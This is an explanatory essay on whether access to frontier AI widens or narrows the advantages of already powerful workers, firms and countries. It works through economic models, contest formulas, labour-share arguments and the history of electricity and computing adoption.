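# Does access to frontier AI add to the advantages of those who already hold power?

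## What the question means and how it can be measured

The least skilled members of a group often gain the most when researchers give everyone in it the same artificial intelligence (AI) tool and the same task. But when people can choose whether to use AI, researchers find most of the use among people, firms and countries that were already ahead.

The question is whether access to the most capable AI systems adds to the advantages of those who already hold power or reduces them. Experiments, taken alone, suggest that it reduces them. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem and found that an AI assistant closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between the more and the less educated. But everyone in the AI group had the assistant on the screen in front of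 them. Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, conjectures that experiments of this kind leave out the "adoption margin", meaning everything between having access to a tool and getting value from it.

### Frontier AI and two kinds of power

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. As better models appear, older ones stop counting as frontier AI. Good AI can therefore become cheap and common in the same year that frontier AI becomes harder to obtain. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, spread across most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. If AI is one of these, its first few years may be a poor guide to its eventual effects, because businesses take a long time to reorganise around such a technology.

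Power is the harder term to define, and political theorists have argued over it for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes two main kinds of definition. Some theorists define power as a capacity to do things. Thomas Hobbes, for example, called it a person's present means of obtaining some future good. Others define it as imposing one's will on other people. Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone can carry out "his own will despite resistance", and Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Stead and Hobbs draw on Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

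That general definition covers two things that need separate evidence. Productive power is the ability to produce more or better work. Power over others is the ability to prevail against someone who wants a different outcome, whether in court, in a market, in politics or in war. According to the reference entry *collective and distributive power*, the sociologist Talcott Parsons called the power of A over B "distributive" and linked it to zero-sum situations, where one side can gain only what the other loses. Productive power has no such limit, since every firm in an industry can double its output.

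A rise in productive power may therefore leave power over others unchanged. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives an example. In its model, each firm automates in the hope of out-producing its rivals and taking a larger share of customers' spending. Because all the firms reason the same way, they expand equally. Output rises and prices fall, but each firm ends up with the share it started with.

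The opposite can happen too. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo. Her landlord's attorney drafts an eviction notice with AI, her insurer uses AI to deny her claim, and she has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges. Suppose that chatbot makes Maria a much better bookkeeper. Her productive power has risen and she may still lose the shop. (Maria is hypothetical, so the case illustrates the logic and is no evidence of how often this happens.)

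AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, link the two kinds of power more closely. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that agents may negotiate and bid directly against other people's agents. When one party has a better model, the other can end up with a worse deal.

Power over others is harder to measure than output. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for tracking how AI shifts power, warns against the common shortcuts of reducing power to a single number and equating it with resources such as money. Its framework also includes how likely one actor's efforts are to change what another does, and how much the other would lose by refusing. By that standard, records of who won and how much the loser lost are more direct evidence of power than counts of chips or subscriptions, which are evidence of an actor's means.

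### Whose gap, and at what level

The question concerns five kinds of actor: workers, firms, countries, governments and the companies that develop AI models. Countries and governments need separate treatment because a government's use of AI can strengthen it against its own citizens as well as foreign rivals. AI developers differ from the other actors because they sell the tool that the others use, and can use it themselves before they sell it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that rivals have repeatedly challenged the leaders in model technology, but that the computing power, data and skills needed to build models remain concentrated enough that a handful of companies could still secure a lasting advantage.

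AI can narrow gaps at one level, such as between workers in a firm, while widening them at another, such as between firms. In an invented example, two firms have two workers each. Firm A's workers produce 100 and 60 units a week, and firm B's produce 50 and 30. Only firm A buys AI, and its weaker worker improves more, so its workers now produce 120 and 100. The gap inside firm A has halved, from 40 units to 20, but the gap between the firms in average output per worker has grown from 40 units to 70. A study of firm A's staff alone would correctly find a narrower gap but miss the wider one between the firms.

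Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, give a subtler reason to expect this pattern. In their model, AI adds the same amount to every worker's output on a task, so differences in skill matter less. Value then shifts to things AI cannot replicate, such as proprietary data, computing infrastructure and distribution networks, whose ownership is far more concentrated than skill. This can raise total inequality, but only under certain conditions. For instance, the technology must be proprietary rather than a commodity. Chen and Meng say that they describe a mechanism and do not establish whether total inequality will rise or fall.

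Income inequality can move in opposite directions between and within countries for decades. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues, writing for VoxEU, found that from 1975 to 2010 relative inequality fell between countries, largely because China and India grew so fast, but tended to rise within countries.

### Four links between a tool and a gain

Internet researchers faced a similar puzzle twenty years ago, when people who had gained a connection still did not benefit equally. They came to distinguish a first-level divide in access, a second-level divide in skills and use, and a third-level divide in tangible benefits. Van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues (2017), in *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality*, surveyed 1,101 Dutch internet users and found that weaker skills lead to less use, and less use to fewer benefits. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) applies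 the first two levels to AI. For the question of power, it is worth splitting the chain from access to benefits into four links.

Access means being allowed to use a given model and able to pay for it. It comes in degrees. Sharp and colleagues distinguish whether an actor can get an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many agents the actor can run. Two law firms may both "have AI" even if one uses a free chatbot and the other runs hundreds of copies of a much stronger model.

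Uptake is the share of people with access who use the model. Personal enthusiasm explains only part of it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and found that uptake was almost twice as high where employers promoted chatbots.

The effect of use is how much using the model changes a user's output or success. Trials measure this effect, and its size depends on the task. *Verified, not generated* (2026) argues that AI narrows gaps between users when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, but widens gaps or does harm when users must decide for themselves what to accept. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people using AI as a tool. Sharp and colleagues doubt that AI would still narrow gaps if agents ran whole workflows with little human input.

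Capture is the share of the resulting gain that the user keeps, as opposed to employers, customers or suppliers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish payroll records and found no effect on earnings, ruling out anything larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. That held even for workers who used chatbots daily or reported substantial productivity gains. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Employers had little gain to take, though, since an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put average time savings at just 3%. The records also stop in December 2024, so they would not show any later effect. As an extreme case, Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

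As a rough calculation, the links multiply:

average gain for a group = share with access × uptake × effect of use × capture

Suppose that everyone has access to the tool and keeps the whole gain from using it. Members of a weaker group gain 30% if they use it, but only 20% of them do, so the group's average gain is 6%. Members of a stronger group gain only 15% if they use it, but 60% of them do, so their average gain is 9%. The gap between the groups widens, even though the tool helps weaker users twice as much as stronger ones. Differences in use alone could in principle reconcile the experiments with the data on actual use, because an experiment would measure the gains among users (30% and 15%) and national statistics would measure the group averages (6% and 9%).

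If only half of the weaker group has access to the tool, and those users keep only half of what they gain, the 6% shrinks to 1.5%.

The multiplication can mislead because the 30% is an average over everyone to whom researchers gave the tool, and people who start using it unprompted may benefit more or less than that. If the 20% who use it now have the most to gain, tripling uptake would less than triple the total benefit.

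### Absolute gaps and ratios

Whether a gap has widened also depends on whether it is measured as the difference between two groups' levels or as the ratio between them. If a small firm's output rises from 10 units to 20 while a large firm's rises from 100 to 150, the difference grows from 90 to 130, but the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5.

The same difficulty arises with the two groups in the earlier example. Suppose the weaker group starts at 100 and the stronger at 200. With the uptake given above, they end at 106 and 218, so the gap widens in both absolute and relative terms. If the weaker group raised its uptake to 30%, it would match the stronger group's 9% gain and the ratio would stay at 2, but the absolute gap would still grow. To keep that gap at 100, the weaker group would need an uptake of 60%, the same as the stronger group's, and the two would end at 118 and 218.

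The same VoxEU column reports that the world's relative Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has it all) fell from 0.739 in 1975 to 0.631 in 2010, while the absolute version rose dramatically. Ravallion's *Competing concepts of inequality in the globalization debate* traces much of the disagreement over globalisation to differences of this sort, with the two sides making conflicting factual claims because they cared about different kinds of inequality. Arguments about AI can easily run into the same confusion.

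In some contests for power over others, whoever is ahead takes everything, as in an auction or a race to find a software flaw before its owner repairs it. A very small gap on either measure can then decide the result.

### Advantages that persist and advantages that compound

An advantage persists if it stays roughly the same size over time, and it compounds if the current lead increases later gains. Suppose a leader starts at 110 and a follower at 100, and both gain 10 units a year. After ten years they stand at 210 and 200. The lead of 10 has persisted, but it has fallen from 10% to 5% of the follower's total. If the leader also gains a fifth of its current lead each year, the lead grows to 12 after one year, 14.4 after two, and about 62 after ten.

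Sharp and colleagues describe one way AI could add to a dominant firm's advantage. The firm uses its proprietary data to run better agents, the better service attracts more users, and those users generate more data, which improves the agents further. Smaller rivals may be unable to keep up.

Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, propose testing for compounding by examining whether a process magnifies small initial differences. They show that two people can drift apart when both are gaining, when both are losing, or when one gains and the other loses. A wide gap at one moment therefore doesn't prove compounding, and neither does the leader's continued improvement. Their measure, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average logarithmic rate at which a small starting distance grows. A positive value means that people who start nearly equal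 drift apart. In the example above, the lead multiplies by 1.2 each year, so the exponent is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. Real processes tend to run into limits, though. Bask and Bask quote a warning from the sociologist Robert Merton, who named this kind of cumulative advantage the "Matthew effect": "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading".

### What would count as evidence

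People writing about the internet named two long-run possibilities. In "normalization", prices fall and the gaps in access and use close. In "stratification", people carry their existing advantages into the new technology. Imas calls the AI versions "catch-up" and "lock-in".

Evidence would support the view that frontier AI concentrates power if it showed stronger actors further ahead once all four links are counted, in both the ratio and the absolute gap. The support would be stronger if the actors who get the best models first were still ahead after everyone else had them, and stronger still if their lead had grown in the meantime. In direct contests, the view would gain support if well-resourced parties won more often than they did before either side had AI.

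The view that access to frontier AI spreads power is right only if uptake rises faster among weaker groups than among stronger ones, the weaker groups keep a good part of what they gain, and leads fade once rivals get equivalent models. Tenants starting to win cases against landlords who have lawyers, or small firms taking customers from large ones, would be stronger evidence for this view than trials in which novices write better memos.

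Some results often cited in this debate support neither side by themselves. A trial with equal access tests the effect of use but not the other three links. A survey may find heavier use among the rich, but this is expected early on under both catch-up and lock-in, because some group has to adopt first. To distinguish the two, researchers have to measure the same groups repeatedly, for long enough that slower adopters have had a real chance to catch up.

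## What economic models predict

In some economic models, AI narrows gaps between people or firms, and in others it widens them. The models differ mostly in a few factual assumptions, such as whether AI does the work for its user or makes the user's skill more productive. Researchers can check most of these assumptions, so observation could refute each model.

### A skill floor and a skill multiplier

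Suppose a novice produces 40 units of work a day, an expert produces 80, and an AI system can produce 70 acceptable units by itself. The novice hands the job to the AI and rises to 70, while the expert, who already produces more than the AI, doesn't use it and stays at 80. The ratio of the expert's output to the novice's falls from 2 to 1.14, and the absolute gap falls from 40 units to 10.

Now suppose that the AI makes mistakes and its user has to catch them. The expert can check the work and the novice can't, so AI multiplies the expert's output by 1.5 but the novice's by only 1.2. The expert's output rises from 80 to 120 and the novice's from 40 to 48, which increases the ratio between them from 2 to 2.5 and the gap from 40 to 72.

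In Chen and Meng's model, which falls between these two cases, AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. They think of AI as writing a first draft. A novice and an expert who type the same prompt get equally good drafts, and the expert's skill shows only in the editing. Adding 30 units to each worker's output gives 70 and 110, so the ratio falls to 1.57 but the gap is still 40. As support, they cite a customer-support study in which the weakest agents gained 35% and the best gained almost nothing. That result looks more like a floor than a fixed addition, though, because adding the 14 units that make up the novice's 35% gain should also have raised the expert's output by 17.5%.

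If an expert produces twice as much as a novice, the ratio stays at 2 when AI multiplies both outputs equally, and widens only when AI multiplies the expert's output by more. Chen and Meng expect it to widen on analytical tasks such as difficult diagnoses and complex legal strategy, where AI extends an experienced practitioner's judgement. Better models make fewer mistakes, which should turn some multiplier tasks into floor tasks. But they also let people attempt harder work, where mistakes are again hard to spot.

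The floor model would be wrong if experts gained as large a percentage as novices on tasks where AI's output is reliable. The multiplier model would be wrong if novices kept pace with experts on tasks where AI often errs and nobody else checks the result.

Even if AI raises the quality of novices' work, it may not help them get hired. In Chen and Meng's model, employers who see similar AI-assisted work from every applicant can no longer tell who is skilled, so they rely more on degrees and other credentials. That would favour people who could afford the credentials. Chen and Meng present this as an untested prediction.

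### Assistants and autonomous workers

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, ask what happens once firms reorganise around AI. In their model, everyone has the same amount of time but different amounts of knowledge, and each job involves a problem of unpredictable difficulty. People who can't solve their problem can ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes some of the helper's time. Firms therefore form two layers, in which less knowledgeable people do the routine work and more knowledgeable people handle the problems they can't solve.

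In this model, AI is a technology that turns computing power into agents, all with the same level of knowledge, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time. Non-autonomous AI can only answer questions, while autonomous AI can also do jobs by itself.

As an example of the paper's formulas, suppose an AI can solve 85% of problems, a beginner can solve 10% alone, and answering a question takes the AI half as long as doing a job. If the AI is a non-autonomous assistant, the beginner completes 85% of jobs with its help. Spare computing power has no other use, so competition drives its price to zero and the beginner earns the full 0.85 of a job's value. If the same AI can also work alone, its time is worth 0.85 per job, and the beginner has to pay for it. Asking for help on 90% of jobs, at half a job's time each, costs about 0.38, which leaves the beginner with 0.47. The beginner's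 pay is almost halved, although the AI is just as knowledgeable, because the computing power used to help the beginner could be doing jobs instead.

Ide and Talamàs conclude that the most knowledgeable people do best with autonomous AI and the least knowledgeable with non-autonomous AI. Before AI, firms competed for human workers and paid them more than the workers could have produced alone. Autonomous agents cost only what they would produce alone, so experts who supervise them have cheaper staff. Non-autonomous AI can't do routine work, so it doesn't give experts this cheaper staff, and it may compete with them as an adviser. Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so a rule that limited autonomy would trade some output for more equality.

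The effect of autonomous AI also depends on how much it knows. If it knows about as much as a routine worker, the best experts move to supervising agents and leave human workers with less able supervisors, so the least knowledgeable can end up worse off. If it knows as much as the people who handle exceptions, the least knowledgeable gain from cheap advice, the most knowledgeable gain from cheap staff, and the losers are in between. People whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always lose. These results assume that some people still know more than the AI. In an extension where AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose as well.

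The same AI system could have opposite effects in rich and poor countries. Handling exceptions takes more knowledge in an economy with a better-educated population, so an AI that counts as a routine worker in a rich country may count as an expert in a poorer one.

Ide and Talamàs suggest that this explains the puzzle about experiments and real-world data. Experiments mostly test AI as an assistant. But a study of job advertisements found that postings for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's launch while postings for executives rose, which would fit firms treating AI as a junior colleague. This is weak evidence, because hiring also depends on interest rates and many other things. A stronger test would track pay at firms that give whole jobs to AI agents of roughly junior ability. If pay rose faster for the least knowledgeable staff than for the experts, the model would be wrong.

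### Which part of a job AI takes over

Workers can end up worse paid even when the gap in output narrows. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats an occupation as a set of tasks that every worker in it must be able to do. When automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. When it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

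They illustrate this with two clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept the problem-solving. The number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as working out prices but still counted and stocked goods. Their numbers rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their average real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

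Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. Removing expert tasks predicted lower relative wages and higher employment, and removing inexpert tasks predicted the reverse. They acknowledge that employment may have fallen for another reason, which is that customers need fewer clerks once clerks become more productive.

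The model in *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) implies that the same technology can make elite occupations harder to enter and others easier to enter. AI that lets novices do expert work would thus help new entrants at the expense of people already in those occupations. Employers could keep much of the gain as wages fall. The model would be wrong about the direction of these effects if AI took over the hardest part of many occupations and their pay rose while employment in them fell.

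### Firm size and the cost of getting started

A firm usually has to connect an AI system to its records, check security and train staff before it gets much from it. If that costs about the same whatever the firm's size, adoption follows a simple rule:

adopt if number of workers × gain per worker > fixed cost

Suppose the fixed cost of adopting an AI tool is $500,000, and the tool earns a firm $2,000 per worker over its planning period. A firm then needs 250 workers to break even. A firm with 1,000 workers gains $1.5 million. A firm with 50 would lose $400,000, so it does not adopt the tool, even though its workers would have benefited just as much.

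Pay-per-use pricing weakens this advantage. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) explains that commercial language models are priced per token of input and output, whereas buyers of traditional software know its cost in advance. If the 50-person firm can start for $20,000 and then pay $500 per worker for use, it gains $75,000 for its initial $20,000, so it adopts. But the bill is harder to predict because customers have little control over the length of the answers, and a small firm may be less able to absorb an unexpectedly high charge.

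The price of tokens may not be the main obstacle to adoption. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, compared tasks that businesses run through its API and found that tasks costing 1% more were used only 0.29% less. The figure compares different tasks, not the same task before and after a price change. It also covers only businesses that had already adopted AI, so it doesn't explain why others haven't.

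Large firms may also face larger start-up costs. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, splits the cost of adoption into a fixed part, a part that grows with the bank's size and a part for organisational complexity. Big banks run many incompatible systems accumulated through decades of mergers. If the cost of integrating these systems grows faster than the number of workers, adoption can cost small banks less per worker.

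*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the largest American public companies were the most likely to buy ChatGPT's business version but used it less per employee. A fixed cost could explain both results, because buying is worthwhile for a smaller firm only if each of its workers gains a lot.

Which firms adopt AI also affects workers elsewhere in the industry. London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* describes an economist's model in which the least productive firms set the industry's wage floor. When those firms automate, the floor rises and workers receive a larger share of income. When only the leading firms automate further, they widen their lead and keep more of the income as profit.

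If the fixed cost explains why small firms lag, their AI adoption should rise sharply when ready-made products remove most of the integration work. If the gap stays as wide, something else is the cause, perhaps differences in what managers know.

### Leads that feed on themselves

Fixed costs explain how large firms get ahead, but not why their lead would keep growing. It would do so only if it compounded, as in Merton's Matthew effect. Merton's example was science, where famous researchers get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and the credit brings them resources for more work. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have receive more.

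An AI leader could extend its advantage through data from its users, reinvested profit and learning by doing, as staff find out how to use or build the systems. Wealth may also earn higher returns as it grows. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites an example from the economist Thomas Piketty. From 1980 to 2010, the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns, and the returns rose with the size of the endowment. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment.

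Rivals erode leads at the same time, so what matters is which process is faster:

next year's lead = this year's lead × (1 + feedback rate − erosion rate)

A lead that starts at 10, grows by 20% a year through feedback and loses 10% a year to rivals reaches about 26 after ten years. If it loses 30% a year instead, it shrinks to about 3.5 over the same period.

Imitation and competition among model developers can quickly erode a developer's technical lead. Ide and Talamàs quote an industry complaint that a developer finishes a great model and must then "watch it be destroyed by the next update". They also cite a survey in which most businesses were designing their applications to make switching models easy. When customers can switch easily, it is hard for a developer to turn a technical lead into lasting profit, and competition passes much of the benefit on to customers.

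Diminishing returns to data also slow the leader down. Suppose each doubling of data improves a model by the same amount. A developer with twice its rival's data is then ahead by that amount, whether it has 2 million records to the rival's 1 million or 200 million to the rival's 100 million. To widen its lead, it has to increase the ratio of its data to the rival's, which gets harder as the rival grows.

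Infrastructure may be different. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company with its own cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for itself, spread costs over many services and build its model into software that customers already use. It can also supply computing power to its own competitors. Cheaper computation and open-weight models make it easier for others to enter the market, but they still need advanced chips and large data centres.

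If leads compound, followers should take longer and longer to match each new best model. A steady or shrinking lag would be evidence against compounding, at least for models.

### Contests

In a lawsuit or a war, one side's improvement matters only in relation to the other's. Economists often describe such contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, which *Foundations for contest success functions* sets out in its general form. For two sides with efforts x and y, the first side's probability of winning is

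p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. At r = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and at a very high r the side with slightly more effort almost always wins.

Suppose a landlord puts in 4 units of legal effort and a tenant puts in 1. With r = 1, the landlord wins with probability 0.8. If AI doubles what each side's effort achieves, the totals become 8 and 2 and the probability stays at 0.8. If AI instead gives each side 5 extra units of competent legal work, the totals become 9 and 6 and the probability falls to 0.6. If AI leaves efforts unchanged but raises r to 2, perhaps by removing the slips and accidents that sometimes let the weaker side win, the landlord's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.94.

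These are the skill floor and the skill multiplier again, applied to power over others. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models a contest in which better AI raises every player's baseline, much like the 5 extra units. Unequal access changes the odds more directly. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) uses a version of the formula with a separate term for how efficiently each contestant turns effort into results. If a better model doubles only the landlord's efficiency, the landlord's probability of winning rises from 0.8 to 0.89. If it doubles only the tenant's, the landlord's probability falls to 0.67, but the landlord is still more likely to win.

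The results also depend on Tullock's formula, in which only the ratio of efforts matters. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show in a survey that economists can derive it in several ways, for instance from random noise in performance or from a set of axioms. But *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) warns that its properties pass unnoticed into every model built on it. A common alternative makes the odds depend on the *difference* between efforts. The table compares the two rules, with the second set so that both start at 0.8.

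| What AI does to each side's effort | Landlord and tenant | Landlord's chance if the ratio matters | Landlord's chance if the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Doubles it | 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Adds 5 units | 9 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Under the difference rule, equal access never helps the tenant in these examples, and doubling both sides' effort makes things much worse.

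AI may help the poorer side in some kinds of contest and the richer side in others. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, suggests that once both sides in a lawsuit have spent enough, further spending achieves little and the strength of the case decides. Cheap AI lawyers would then help the poorer side. He suggests that war could work the other way, because luck sometimes saves the weaker side but would matter much less when forces are very large, so the biggest spender would almost always win.

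Real win rates, compared before and after both sides adopt equivalent tools, could distinguish these possibilities. If the better-resourced side won less often afterward, the difference rule would be wrong for that kind of contest, at least where AI adds the same amount to each side. If that side won more often, a simple Tullock contest with a fixed r and a common boost would be wrong.

### Owners and workers

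AI may also shift income from workers to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Economists usually measure this by labour's share of national income, with the rest going to capital owners. How these shares change as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative price changes. If σ is below 1, labour and capital are mainly complements. For example, extra hammers are of little use without more workers to swing them, so adding hammers lowers the return on hammers and raises the value of labour. If σ is above 1, labour and capital are mainly substitutes.

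In the standard model with a constant σ, multiplying capital per worker by k multiplies the ratio of owners' income to workers' income by k^((σ−1)/σ). If owners start with a third of all income and capital per worker grows tenfold, their share falls to about 5% when σ = 0.5 and rises to about 61% when σ = 2.

Trammell and Patel accept that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, has been below 1 so far, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, Rognlie (2014) had made a similar objection to Piketty's forecast of rising inequality. Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because sufficiently advanced AI and robots will not need human workers. Capital would then keep producing value as it accumulates, and its share of income would approach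 100%.

Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63. The US Gini for shares in public companies is above 0.9, and much of poorer households' wealth is in houses, which would be of little use in an automated economy. The gap would keep growing, since rich people save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up. Those countries have grown quickly by giving underused workers better equipment, which no longer helps much if workers aren't needed.

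Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers labour's share whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only when σ is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more, but owners' incomes grow faster. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) likewise estimates that more automation would raise average American wages but also increase inequality, because few people own much capital.

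Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but not that it will approach 100%. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or a return on capital that stays above what savers demand, however much capital there is. Savers might want 3–5% a year after depreciation, and fast progress speeds up depreciation because next year's chips reduce the value of this year's. Capital's share could then settle at 60% or 70%. This is a good objection to a share near 100%, but it matters less for the question of power, because a rise from about a third to 70% would already shift income enormously towards owners.

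Another reply is that people will still want things made by people. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that this demand will create jobs nobody can yet imagine. He also doubts that today's property rules would survive with such powerful AI. Trammell's later Forethought essay shows that even a mild taste for human-made goods can push labour's share of income towards 100%, because machine-made goods become so plentiful that doubling them again adds almost no value. He still expects the share to fall. Spending could shift to other scarce goods or to contests such as military competition, and people have limited time for concerts when machines offer better entertainment. In an exchange with Imas, he added that what billionaires buy today doesn't reliably show what everyone would buy in a much richer future.

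Workers could also lose political power. One theory holds that democracy spread because industry needed large numbers of workers who could organise. If so, democracy could weaken once industry stops needing them. Trammell and Patel respond that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which may remain widespread. That is a weak safeguard, and they acknowledge that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress revolts much more easily.

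Labour's share of American income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to the official figures used in *Resolving the automation paradox*. This fall may not support Trammell and Patel, because later work by Rognlie, noted in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing and to the markups firms charge over their costs, not to productive machines. A better test is whether owners' share of income falls as they add machines in industries where machines already do nearly all the work. If it does, labour is still the bottleneck and the condition for runaway inequality has not been met. It would count against Albrecht's view if the stock of AI capital grew many times over and its return, after accounting for obsolescence, stayed far above what savers require.

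## What earlier general-purpose technologies did to existing gaps

Steam power, electricity and computing also arrived in a world of unequal countries, firms and workers, so economists and historians can use them to check some of these assumptions. Each eventually reached many of the weaker actors. Stronger actors usually got the technology sooner or gained more from it, but newcomers sometimes overtook them because they had no old equipment to replace.

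### Countries

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) traces 25 technologies through 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology, Comin and Mestieri fitted a curve of the same shape to every country's use over time. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and this delay is the adoption lag. A lower curve means the country used less of the technology for the size of its economy, a measure they call intensity of use and compare with the average for Western countries. The lag roughly reflects access, while intensity is closer to uptake. The table gives some of their estimates, though the set of countries differs from one technology to another.

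| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 |

The internet reached the average country about eight times faster than electricity did, but the gap in use was about the same for both. Across the 25 technologies studied, adoption lags shrank faster outside the West than within it, so arrival times converged. But intensity of use outside the West fell relative to Western levels, by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented. This trend is loose, since the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation. Some of the widest gaps in use are for machines invented around 1900, such as cars and harvesters, and the gaps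 for digital technologies are narrower.

In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their lags and intensities into a growth model, the gap grew by a factor of 2.95, compared with 3.9 in reality. They describe this as 75% of the divergence. That measure is a little odd, because a model with no divergence would still account for 26%. Counting only the increase gives 67%, and using logarithms, as economists usually do for growth, gives about 80%. Technology explains most of the divergence by any of these measures.

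The late arrival of technologies in poor countries accounts for about half of the income divergence the model produces in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, the lag in arrival between rich and poor countries was shrinking. If the gap in how intensively countries used technologies had stayed at its pre-industrial size, the ratio of rich-country to poor-country incomes would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

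Comin and Mestieri don't explain why intensity diverged. They checked, for example, whether later technologies need more capital, and found no such pattern. Poverty may hold use down, if people buy proportionately more cars and telephones as they get richer. When Comin and Mestieri allowed for this, the share of the divergence explained fell from 75% to 67%, so poverty is probably not the main reason.

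Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries become great powers by spreading general-purpose technologies across many sectors, and that dominating a few leading industries matters less, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that he looked for lessons about competition in AI and found that all three of his cases, the two industrial revolutions and the contest between the United States and Japan in computing, contradicted the usual story about innovation. In computing, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Japan was good at inventing, but the United States had far more software engineers and computer scientists throughout its economy and used computers more widely.

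Three cases are too few to establish a general law, and the main contenders were already among the most advanced economies of their time. If Ding is right, a country that gets frontier AI a year late could still overtake the country that invented it. But it would need many people who can put the technology to work, which most poor countries lack.

### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

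Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many factory owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) argue that the large gains came later, when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on one floor in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest. But this often required a new factory, and it made little sense to scrap an old one that still worked. Devine (1983) calculated that motors supplied about 78% of factories' drive capacity by 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

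The productivity gains from electricity were large when they came. In American manufacturing, output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity wasn't the only cause. The end of mass immigration had made labour much more expensive, and David and Wright think this changed how employers hired and organised their staff.

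Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested the argument on individual factories, using reports that North Carolina collected from 1905 to 1926. Cotton mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10% compared with mills that did not. The gain depended on full electrification. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference that could easily be chance.

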